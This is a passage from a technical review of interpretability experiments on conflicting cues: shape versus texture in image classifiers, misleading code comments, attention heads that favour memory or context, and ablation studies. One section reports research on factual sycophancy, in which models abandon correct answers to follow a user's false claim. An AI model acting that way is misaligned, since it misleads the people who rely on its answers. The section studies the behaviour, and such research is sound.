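| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing texture did. The researchers concluded that CNNs rely on local shape, and that the 2018 result may have reflected local shapes carried over by style transfer. Results from removing two cues at once were consistent with this, with accuracy highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

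These results depend on what the network has learned to classify. In the same kind of test, networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

### Two newer tests that disagree

Kim and colleagues replaced the stylized images with a new set of 6,000, called REFINED-BIAS. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. For each image the researchers find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all of the network's classes, and then average the reciprocals:

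$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct label ranked second counts for 1/2, and one ranked hundredth counts for 1/100. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

Each of the new images contains only one cue, so the cues never conflict, and the test measures how well each one works alone (its sufficiency). A value of 0.49 fits the claim that CNNs have no strong bias towards texture, but a network with that score could still choose the texture in every image where the cues conflict.

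To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained with four kinds of method that should increase the use of shape. REFINED-BIAS detected a shift towards shape for all four, while the 2018 images detected a statistically significant one for only two. The measure from Burgert and colleagues also failed to detect the expected shift, even in networks trained explicitly to favour shape. This check is valid only if each training method has the effect its designers intended. Its results also depend on the categories, and became mixed after the addition of ones without a distinctive shape or texture.

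Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, have a different objection to suppression tests. A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing simply because shuffling destroys more information. To put the two kinds of damage on one scale, they extracted a fixed set of handcrafted features from each image and measured how well those features separate the categories. Their measure $J$ divides the spread between categories by the spread within them, and the damage done by a transformation is

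$$\text{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0 when the categories are as separable as they were in the clean images. The researchers used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape. At comparable SDI values, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what the suppression study had found a year earlier.

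The common scale may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the image operations also changed. Burgert and colleagues chose their smoothing filter for the human comparison partly because Gaussian blur removes more of an object's shape. On a measure of how well edges survive, where 1 means no loss, their filter scored 0.86 and Gaussian blur scored 0.58. Blur scored 0.57 in the checks by Jiang and colleagues, so some of the accuracy that CNNs lose under blur probably comes from lost shape. The SDI also measures damage to handcrafted features, and a CNN may use others. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, images and features they used. It is therefore still unclear whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer may depend on how each cue is removed.

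### What conflict images do measure

None of this contradicts the original observation that CNNs tend to follow texture when the cues disagree. Jiang and colleagues defend conflict images because the images show directly which cue dominates the final decision. Predicting how a classifier will label a disguised or camouflaged object requires a conflict test, since a suppression test would provide only indirect evidence. The conflict test still requires recognizable cues and a count of the answers that match neither cue.

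Researchers differ in how carefully they describe such results. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a shift in preference towards shape and explicitly avoids calling it a reduction in texture reliance. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses the same kind of test but reports that training with language significantly reduces texture reliance, which a conflict test can't establish.

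If the answer is a number, a conflict can show more than a winner. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes experiments in which an image and a piece of text disagree slightly about a quantity. Suppose the image indicates 0.60 and the text 0.50. The model's answer is then

$$\text{answer} = 0.60\,w + 0.50\,(1-w),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the image, so an answer of 0.57 implies a weight of 0.7. In all six models tested, the weight of the image rose with the weight that an ideal observer would give it, based on the model's own errors with each cue alone. This method needs answers on a scale, and there is no midpoint between a cat and an elephant.

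### Code with a misleading comment

Comments and function names describe what a program should do, but only the code determines what it does, and the two often stop matching as programmers change the code. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such conflicts with 45 triplets of short Python functions. In the first version of each function, the description and the code agree. The second changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead, for example from a 0 to a 1. Four open models predicted each function's output, and the researchers ran the code to get the correct answer.

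| Model | Description and code agree | Description changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Unlike the shape bias, the scoring had a separate category for answers that matched neither the code nor the description. Up to 49% of the answers to conflicting functions were errors that matched the misleading description, and this share was often larger than the share that matched the code. The conflict therefore steered the models towards a particular wrong answer rather than just confusing them.

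These figures are not estimates for ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues required every pair to produce a conflict in at least one of the four models. They also didn't include a version with neutral names and no comments, so a model that can't work out what the code does may look like one that can but follows the description instead.

The researchers also asked the models to write three unit tests for each function. A unit test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. The share of correct tests fell by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points when the description had changed and by 30.3 to 43.9 when the code had. Up to 15% of the tests used an input for which the code and the description imply the same value. Such a test is an agreement prompt, so it passes without showing the programmer that the code and the description conflict.

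The researchers then used activation patching to locate the conflicting information. They copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the agreeing version into the conflicting version, or the other way round. They scored each copy by how far it moved the model's preference between the two answers, with 1 for a complete switch. The median best score was 1.01 at the changed word, around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, around layers 23 to 26. These high scores are unsurprising because replacing the changed word's state that early is almost the same as editing the word, and replacing the last token's state that late is almost the same as replacing the answer.

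The middle layers are more informative. Around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens (typically one per run) had a median score of 0.52. In one Qwen2.5 run where the description changed to "odd", part of the effect later appeared at the "0" in the code's test for even numbers. This suggests that a description can change how the model represents the code, as well as compete with the code at the output. But the residual stream at a token combines the outputs of all earlier components at that token, so the patching does not show whether the description and the code have separate pathways. Abdelsalam and colleagues leave that question to later work that would ablate individual components or trace the connections between them.

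### A user against a professor

A prompt can also contain two sources that disagree with each other as well as with the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used such prompts to study factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. To each question they added two false claims, one from the user and one from another source, such as a university professor, each supporting a different wrong option. They also ran each prompt with the two options swapped, so that a more plausible option could not favour either side.

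When the models changed their answers, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is evidence against the view that sycophancy is mainly a bid for the user's approval. In a separate experiment, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about as much influence as it did when the user would see the answer.

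The comparison has the same limitation as the shape bias: it counts only changed answers, so it leaves out how often a model kept its original answer. Two models could favour the professor over the user by the same margin even though one of them rarely follows either. The models do differ greatly in how often they keep their answers. In tests with one claim at a time, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's claim in 78% of cases and a trustworthy source's claim in 98%, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5.

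The user and the professor are separate sources, but they may share a pathway. To test this, the researchers took two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers. The models then followed users less often, but also experts, reference works and tools, even though the researchers had chosen the weights without using prompts with such sources. When they repeated the selection using only prompts with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two sources therefore seem to share part of a pathway in these models, which the contest between user and professor could not have revealed.

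### Five copies of one finding

Repetition can make one source look like several. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented scientific claims and evidence arranged as a graph, in which the same finding can appear as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. In the first condition, one study supports the claim and one contradicts it, so the correct verdict is "mixed". In the second, the supporting study appears five times, and the verdict should still be "mixed". In the third, five different studies support the claim, and the verdict should be "support".

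Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave "support" verdicts 69.4 percentage points more often in the second condition than in the first. The other three models barely changed their verdicts, but two of them, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, raised their stated probability that the claim was true by 4.7 and 5.5 points, which a count of verdicts would not have shown.

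## Rescaling attention heads when memory and context disagree

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether recall and copying use separate parts of a model by strengthening or weakening single attention heads and checking whether the answer to a conflict prompt changes. Counting answers alone cannot show whether the parts are separate. The early studies reported that one or two heads could largely control the choice between memory and prompt. Two replications in 2025 reproduced many of the measurements but gave a different account of what the best-known heads do.

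### Frequent facts and rare ones

Yu and colleagues first tested whether models are more likely to answer from memory, despite a conflicting prompt, when the fact appeared more often in their training text. The Pythia models suited this test because their training text is public. The researchers counted how often each country and each capital appears in its 210 million documents and sorted their 62,992 conflict prompts into ten groups, from rarest to most frequent.

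Pythia-1.4b gave the real capital more often for countries that appeared more often. It was also less likely to copy a false capital that appeared frequently, such as Beijing, than an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Copying and stored knowledge may therefore interact, since a route that only repeated a word from the prompt should work about equally well for both. Larger models gave more memorized answers overall, and the increase appeared first for the most frequent countries.

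Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models and again found an effect of model size. The effect of a country's frequency appeared clearly in only 17 of them and was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Frequency may stop mattering when a model is trained on so much more text that it stores even rare facts reliably. The frequency measure could also be inaccurate, because the researchers had to use general word frequencies instead of frequencies in the models' own training data.

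### A memory head in Pythia

Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. Head attribution measures $\Delta_h$, how much head $h$ directly adds to the logit difference $D$. Yu and colleagues calculated $\Delta_h$ on 200 prompts. The model had answered half of these from memory and half from the prompt. Heads with consistently positive scores were candidate "memory heads", and those with consistently negative scores were candidate "in-context heads". They chose the head from each group whose rescaling changed the most answers in the intended direction.

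Rescaling multiplies what the head passes on by a number $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ the head is intact, with $\alpha=0$ it is removed, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its contribution. If nothing else in the model reacts, $D$ changes by

$$(\alpha-1)\,\Delta_h.$$

The best setting for the memory head (head 7 in layer 15) was $\alpha=-0.7$. If the head normally adds 2 to $D$, removing it lowers $D$ by 2. This setting lowers $D$ by 3.4, because the head now subtracts 1.4 and pushes the output towards London. An answer that changes at $-0.7$ therefore doesn't show that the memorized answer depended on the head.

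Across all the prompts, this rescaling raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share from memory from 43% to 4%. It also removed the frequency effect. The opposite shift was much harder to produce, since amplifying the memory head raised memorized answers only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different intervention, which induced copying more easily than it restored recall.

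Some of the gain came from prompts that the model had not been answering from memory. Before the rescaling, 31% of the answers named neither city, and most of these repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". That share fell by about 21 percentage points, which accounts for roughly a third of the 60-point rise in answers from the prompt. The number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" also rose, from 7,961 to 57,440. A model that restates the prompt's sentence is likely to finish it with the prompt's city, so a loss of recall is not the only possible explanation for the gain. Yu and colleagues suggested that the rescaling makes the model attend more to the prompt, and left this for further experiments.

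To see what the memory head writes, they decomposed its weights into output directions and listed the tokens closest to each. Many were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greek" and "Brazil". This fits a head that recalls facts about places, but the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the list doesn't show whether the head makes those words more or less likely. Using a different sample of prompts, the researchers also found another head, in layer 11, that had a similar effect on the answers but no recognizable theme.

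Rescaling the same heads by the same multipliers did not work on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains. Answers from memory and from the prompt both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. A head that controlled a general choice between memory and prompt should have worked there too. The researchers attributed the failure to their memory head being specific to geography.

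### Two heads that lower the copied word

Ortu and colleagues built their prompts from CounterFact. The full iPhone prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the true answer above the false one in 4% of 10,000 such prompts, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%.

The two copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 are head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero. They lowered the false word's logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. They also contributed less to the true word's logit than the average head in their layers.

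To strengthen these heads, the researchers multiplied one attention weight in each, the weight from the last position to the false answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so multiplying one weight by 5 makes that position's contribution five times as large and leaves the others unchanged. In GPT-2, changing 2 of 33,264 attention weights raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised it from 30% to 50%. The researchers tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that gave the most true answers.

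A rough calculation shows how this can work without directly raising the logit of the true answer, "Apple". The two heads together normally lower the logit of "Google" by about 2.2. If all of that effect comes through the two altered weights, and later components don't change their output in response, multiplying the weights by 5 lowers the logit by about 10.9 instead. The additional drop of almost 9 can be enough to make "Apple" the top answer.

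McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already worked out what the layer-10 head does in ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

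To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with removing its direct effect entirely:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with only suppression kept}}{\text{change in output with the head removed}}.$$

The change in output is the average distance between the altered and intact models' next-token probabilities. On web text like GPT-2's training data, suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. None of the three steps involves checking whether the copied word is true. The head also responds to a prediction that other components have already made, so its activity on a conflict prompt partly results from copying.

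### The replications

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam retested these findings in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Both identified the same heads in GPT-2 and found that amplifying them produced many more true answers. When Campregher and colleagues amplified randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with multipliers up to 10, GPT-2 mostly kept giving the false answer, so the effect is specific to the two heads.

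Readers of the first replication need to watch one word. Dotsinski and colleagues call the intervention an "ablation", and a column headed "Ablated" contains results for heads whose attention they had multiplied by 5. In the usual sense of the word, that column would mean that removing the heads raises true answers from 5% to 46%. Removing them has the opposite effect, as the counts from Campregher and colleagues for GPT-2 show:

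| Multiplier for the two heads' attention to the false answer | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 65 |
| 1 (intact) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The fall at 100 is a sign of general damage, because the model then mostly gives answers that match neither candidate.

#### Unknown facts and leaked answers

Ortu and colleagues reported filtering their prompts for facts that the model knew. But when Dotsinski and colleagues checked, only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts passed this single-source baseline, compared with 9,137 of the Pythia-6.9B prompts. The unknown facts do not account for the effect of the two heads, because amplifying the heads still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46% on a refiltered set of 6,098 prompts.

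Answer leakage in the prompts explains much more. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contains the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. Examples from Dotsinski and colleagues include "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". The model can answer "Honda" by copying from the question, so the conflict is between two words in the prompt and need not involve memory. The prompt about the Apple A5 processor, which Yu and colleagues used to illustrate their CounterFact test, has the same problem.

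With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts that contained it but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers matched neither candidate. The intervention favours true answers that appear in the prompt because it amplifies only the heads' attention to the false word. It does not add to the suppression of "Honda" in the subject's name, so the model can still copy it.

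The 23% is hard to interpret as a measure of recall, because Campregher and colleagues used the original prompts, many of which test facts that GPT-2 had not been shown to recall. The share could be higher for facts it can recall. The Pythia-6.9B results are better evidence, since most of that model's prompts passed the baseline and only 2,855 of the 10,000 contained the answer. Among the prompts that did not contain the answer, amplification raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

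The leak also affects where the memorized fact seems to be located. Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2's early layers, support for the true answer was strongest at the subject's position, which looked like the start of a recall route. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, the pattern was clear for cars but not for arts and entertainment, where names rarely contain the answer. Cars and computers made up over half the prompts. After amplification, true answers outnumbered false ones only in those two topics and in internet and telecoms.

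#### True statements and new wordings

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one. Amplifying the heads reduced GPT-2's share of true answers to below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and when it missed the true answer it mostly continued with "the" or "also". The heads evidently suppress whatever word the model is about to copy, true or false. If they suppressed only false information, amplifying them should have made little difference. Conflict prompts could not have shown this, because the copied word in them is always the false one.

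The original prompts encourage copying because they repeat a sentence word for word up to the missing answer, so the false answer also completes a repeated pattern. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repetition with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2's share of true answers was 49.8%, compared with 5% for the repeated sentence. The researchers also required the model to answer the question correctly when it was asked alone, so the two figures come from different sets of facts, and some of the difference may reflect easier facts.

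A smaller change in wording had a similar effect on the original facts. Campregher and colleagues changed the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and left the second as it was. Without amplification, true answers rose from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000. Much of the prompt's apparent dominance in GPT-2 therefore comes from the model continuing a repeated sentence.

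Amplifying the heads on the question prompts gave 2,751 true answers, 175 false ones, and about 1,400 that matched neither. Dotsinski and colleagues report 94% true, but they exclude the answers that matched neither. Including them lowers the share to 64%. We would expect many such answers if the heads remove the copied word without replacing it with the true one.

Dotsinski and colleagues tried the same approach in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. They switched off the head that most favoured the false answer and, in a separate test, multiplied the two heads that most favoured the true answer by 5. Each intervention was only mildly effective, and the share of true answers rose from 15% to 22%. The relevant heads may be less specialized in this model, or head attribution may fail to find them.

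### Heads that serve both sources

Campregher and colleagues found an attention head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B that supports the false answer when the question is about a location and the true answer when it is about a language. This contradicts the assumption, made in the search for memory heads and in-context heads, that each head has one role. The head's contribution varies widely between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.78 logits) but averages only 0.03 logits over the whole dataset, so a search based on averages would miss it.

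Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma-2b that switch roles between a single false sentence and a longer passage. They call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, which is memory stored in the model's weights. Such heads make it risky to combine interventions. The researchers ranked heads whose individual removal raised the probability of the memorized answer after a coherent false passage. Removing the top head raised that probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

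They explain how this can happen with a two-layer transformer that has one head in each layer. The first head marks the word to copy. The second attends both to that word and to the subject of the fact. It copies the marked word, and it turns the subject into the memorized answer. Since its attention weights must sum to 1, the two sources compete for them. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the attention scores of the marked word and the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ the strengths with which the head writes the copied and the memorized answer. Copying wins if

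$$e^{C_1}C_3 > e^{C_2}C_4.$$

Suppose $e^{C_1}=8$ and $e^{C_2}=2$, both answers have a strength of 5, and no other position matters. The second head gives 80% of its attention to the marked word and 20% to the subject, so copying adds 4 logits and recall adds 1. Removing the first head erases the mark, and $e^{C_1}$ drops to 1. The subject now gets two thirds of the attention, so recall adds 3.3 logits and copying adds 1.7. Recall's contribution has more than tripled, although the stored fact and the head that retrieves it are unchanged. The contributions of copying and recall therefore depend on each other in this model, even though it contains no separate gate or backup.

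In the intact model, both heads look like context heads, because removing either one weakens copying. If both are removed, the model gives neither answer, because the second head is also the one that recalls the fact. Li and colleagues prove that this failure occurs in their model, and that training can produce a head with both roles in a simplified version of it.

Their remedy is a method called JUICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It first uses four example facts to find heads that shift the answer in the desired direction under every type of prompt tested, and discards heads that help with one type and hurt with another. The model then runs once without changes, and the method saves the outputs of the selected heads. In a second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output to the head's current output. If $x$ is a head's input in the first run and $\tilde x$ its input in the second, after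 changes to earlier heads, the two approaches compare as follows:

$$\text{one run: } \alpha\,h(\tilde x), \qquad \text{two runs: } h(\tilde x)+\beta\,h(x).$$

With $\beta=-1$ in the example, the method cancels the first head's output and subtracts the second head's saved original output from its new one. Recall ends up at $3.3-1=2.3$ and copying at $1.7-4=-2.3$, so the memorized answer scores higher. The saved output represents what the head did in the original conflict, while the new output may already reflect a different role.

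The table shows Gemma-2b's average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact. The head-removal method comes from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JUICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JUICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

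Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities, but the method also worked on other kinds of fact, unlike the memory head in Pythia. With coherent passages, the model almost never gave the correct answer without intervention. The intervention could still recover most of the facts, so the passage had not erased them.

JUICE's success is not evidence for two separate routes, though. The method boosts some heads and weakens others, so its success doesn't show how much recall contributed before the intervention. Pham also applied it to contradictory facts that models had learned in training, where both answers come from memory, and filtering the selected heads improved its success rate in every model tested.

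### What suppression reveals about recall

When Ortu and colleagues removed the two suppressing heads from GPT-2, true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Removing either a recall route or a pure suppressor would produce such a fall.

Amplifying the heads is more informative about recall, but only indirectly. Lowering the logit of "Google" cannot by itself select "Apple" from about 50,000 tokens, so something else has to support "Apple". That could be copying if the subject's name contains the answer, but recall is the most likely source if the name doesn't contain it and the model has demonstrably learned the fact. The gain in Pythia-6.9B on prompts without such a leak is therefore some evidence that the model can recall facts when copying is suppressed.

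It remains unclear whether recall was already contributing before the suppression. Ortu and colleagues found that the logits of both answers rise to about 15 through GPT-2's later layers, which suggests that it was. But copying "Google" might also raise the logits of similar words, including "Apple". That would fit the finding that the true answer won more often when the two words had similar meanings, although the researchers describe this as the model confusing similar words. Tracking a third company that neither the prompt nor memory supports could test this. If "Apple" rises well above that company while "Google" is still winning, recall is active during the conflict. If "Apple" and the third company rise together, the high logit of "Apple" may come from copying.

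## Removing a whole route to see whether the other takes over

Rescaling one or two attention heads can change which answer the model gives, but a route may depend on dozens of heads, and the rest may keep it working. A stronger test is to remove the whole group. If the model still gives the same answer, some other route can produce it. If the model switches to a competing answer, the new answer didn't depend on the removed heads. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about patients whose brain injuries destroyed one ability and spared another.

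### Two ways of losing the ability to read

In neuropsychology, a dissociation is a large gap between a patient's results on two tasks, and a double dissociation is a pair of patients with opposite gaps. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. A single gap might only mean that one task is harder and suffers first from any damage. KT and WB together count against that explanation, because each did well on the kind of word the other found hard.

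The usual explanation is the dual-route model of reading, described in *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* (Danelli, Marelli and colleagues, 2015). One route converts letters into sounds by rule, and the other looks up the whole word. Only the rules can produce a pronunciation for a made-up word such as "sploice", because it has no entry to look up. "Yacht" breaks the rules, so only the lookup gets it right. The two routes run in parallel, and either can handle a regular word. On this account, KT had lost much of the lookup route and WB had lost the rules.

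The routes may still share parts. In a brain-imaging experiment, Danelli and colleagues had 20 people read regular Italian words mixed either with made-up words or with words whose pronunciation the rules don't determine. Some brain areas were active in only one setting. Others were active in both, probably because both routes need the same early visual and late speech processing.

A double dissociation is also weaker evidence for separate routes than it seems. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* compares it to one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse pattern. People digest both foods with almost entirely the same system, and the allergies affect small chemical steps that differ.

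In another of Chater's examples, a double dissociation comes entirely from backups, with no specialized parts. People normally use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write sitting down.

Artificial neural networks have produced double dissociations too. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined a network that pronounces words via their meaning and has no separable components. Damage could impair its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse. Bullinaria argues that most such results reflect differences in terminology or in how often each word appeared in training, and that damage to a network without modules otherwise produces only single dissociations. But Bullinaria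 also reports that general damage to such a network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Researchers who lesion a language model therefore have to match the tasks for difficulty and frequency.

### Copying tokens and copying words

The reading model inspired *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that language models use two kinds of induction head to copy text. Token induction heads, which researchers already knew about, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the word spans several tokens.

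To find the concept heads, the researchers built prompts from a string of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random string was then repeated, followed only by "w", so a model that copies should continue with "ax". In a corrupted version, different random tokens replaced the whole first half, which left nothing to copy.

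The researchers took a head's output from the intact run, at the last random token before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted run. If $c_2$ is the word's second token, the head's concept score is the average over 1,024 names of

$$P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt}).$$

At that position, the next token is "w" and the one after it is "ax". A head that only copies the next token should not make "ax" more likely, so a high score suggests that the head copies the whole word. For the token score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

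The token and concept scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models tested, so few heads rank highly on both. Attention patterns fit this division. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the word's first token, "window", and its concept heads attended to its last token, "ane", although some heads attended to both. Single heads had tiny effects, which is a good reason to remove them in groups. The highest concept score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, about ten times the runner-up.

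### What each removal breaks

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the first nine items of a second list, and scored the first token of the tenth. The second list could repeat the words, translate them, put them in capitals, or give synonyms or antonyms. In another version both lists contained random tokens. To remove a group, the researchers replaced the output of its highest-scoring heads at every position with the heads' average output on ordinary text. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

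| Task | Route that can solve it | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Token only | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Concept only | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Either | Stays high | Stays high |
| Putting words in capitals | Either | Stays high | Stays high |

The top two rows show a double dissociation within a single network, which avoids comparing two patients with different brains and injuries. The other rows show that each route can take over from the other.

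These results don't show that the routes are strictly independent, meaning that each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is active. Feucht and colleagues say the routes operate independently, but they measured accuracy, which stays high as long as the right token ranks first. The same results could come from two routes whose contributions add, or from one route that becomes active only after the other is removed. The researchers also removed only one group of heads at a time. Removing both would show whether copying English words depends on these heads at all or has a third route.

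A failure after ablation also doesn't show what the removed heads carried. Function vector heads, which carry information about what task the model is doing, are necessary for translation too. When the researchers removed them, accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms fell much as it did when they removed the concept heads. They had to swap heads between prompts to tell the two groups apart. Swapping concept heads changed which word the model translated, while swapping function vector heads could change the language of the output.

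The two routes were less clearly separated in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, which the concept route should have handled. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the routes may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. For small groups of heads, the two rankings also overlapped more in Pythia and OLMo than in the Llama models.

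Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b damaged its translation of single-token French words less than its translation of words with two or three tokens, although the gap between translation and verbatim copying was still visible. When a word is a single token, copying the next token is nearly the same operation as copying the next word, so token heads may be able to help with the translation.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

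With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b no longer copied a long sentence exactly, but it kept most of the meaning. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it left out "not without pleasure". The concept heads can still supply the meaning of each word, but several wordings fit the same meaning, and the heads that normally select the exact token are gone. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient with deep dyslexia who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

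Llama-3-8b paraphrased code in the same way. When asked to copy a loop that collects every second item of a list, it wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. The other three models wrote code that was not equivalent to the original.

These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Pythia's paraphrases were poor at 32 heads and much closer to the original at 16. The models also had trouble repeating a whole list of English words from the beginning. Llama-3-8b repeated the words without the numbering, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used them, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of them. In the accuracy test, by contrast, the prompt already contained nine of the ten repeated words, so the surviving route can apparently continue a copy more reliably than it can start one.

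### How these tasks differ from conflict prompts

A nonsense string or a translation has one correct answer, and the experiment measures whether the model can still produce it after a route is removed. With a conflict prompt, there are two possible answers, and the test measures which one the model gives. Tasks that only one route can solve are therefore good evidence of what each route can do alone, but they can't show which route would determine the output when the two favor different answers. Both routes in the copying study also read from the prompt, whereas in the capitals test one answer comes from the prompt and the other from memory.

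Translation prompts come close to creating a conflict between the two routes. In one example, the tenth French word is "saumons". A route that copied tokens would continue the second list with "saumons", while the concept route supports "salmon". The same prompts would become a conflict test if researchers counted how often a model without its concept heads writes the French word.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation between whole abilities. Removing neurons selected on language tasks reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%, averaged over six models. The damaged models made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. Models that lost neurons for physical reasoning showed the opposite pattern, writing well-formed sentences but reaching wrong conclusions. This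 is evidence of specialization, but grammar and physical reasoning are not alternative routes to the same answer, so neither could take over from the other.

There may also be more than one group of heads whose removal has a given effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search, run separately on two tasks, for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a language disorder. The two groups usually shared more heads than chance would predict, but removing only the shared heads never reproduced the disorder, and neither did removing only the heads specific to one group. Treating either group, or their overlap, as the location of the ability would therefore be a mistake.

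### Images that contradict stored knowledge

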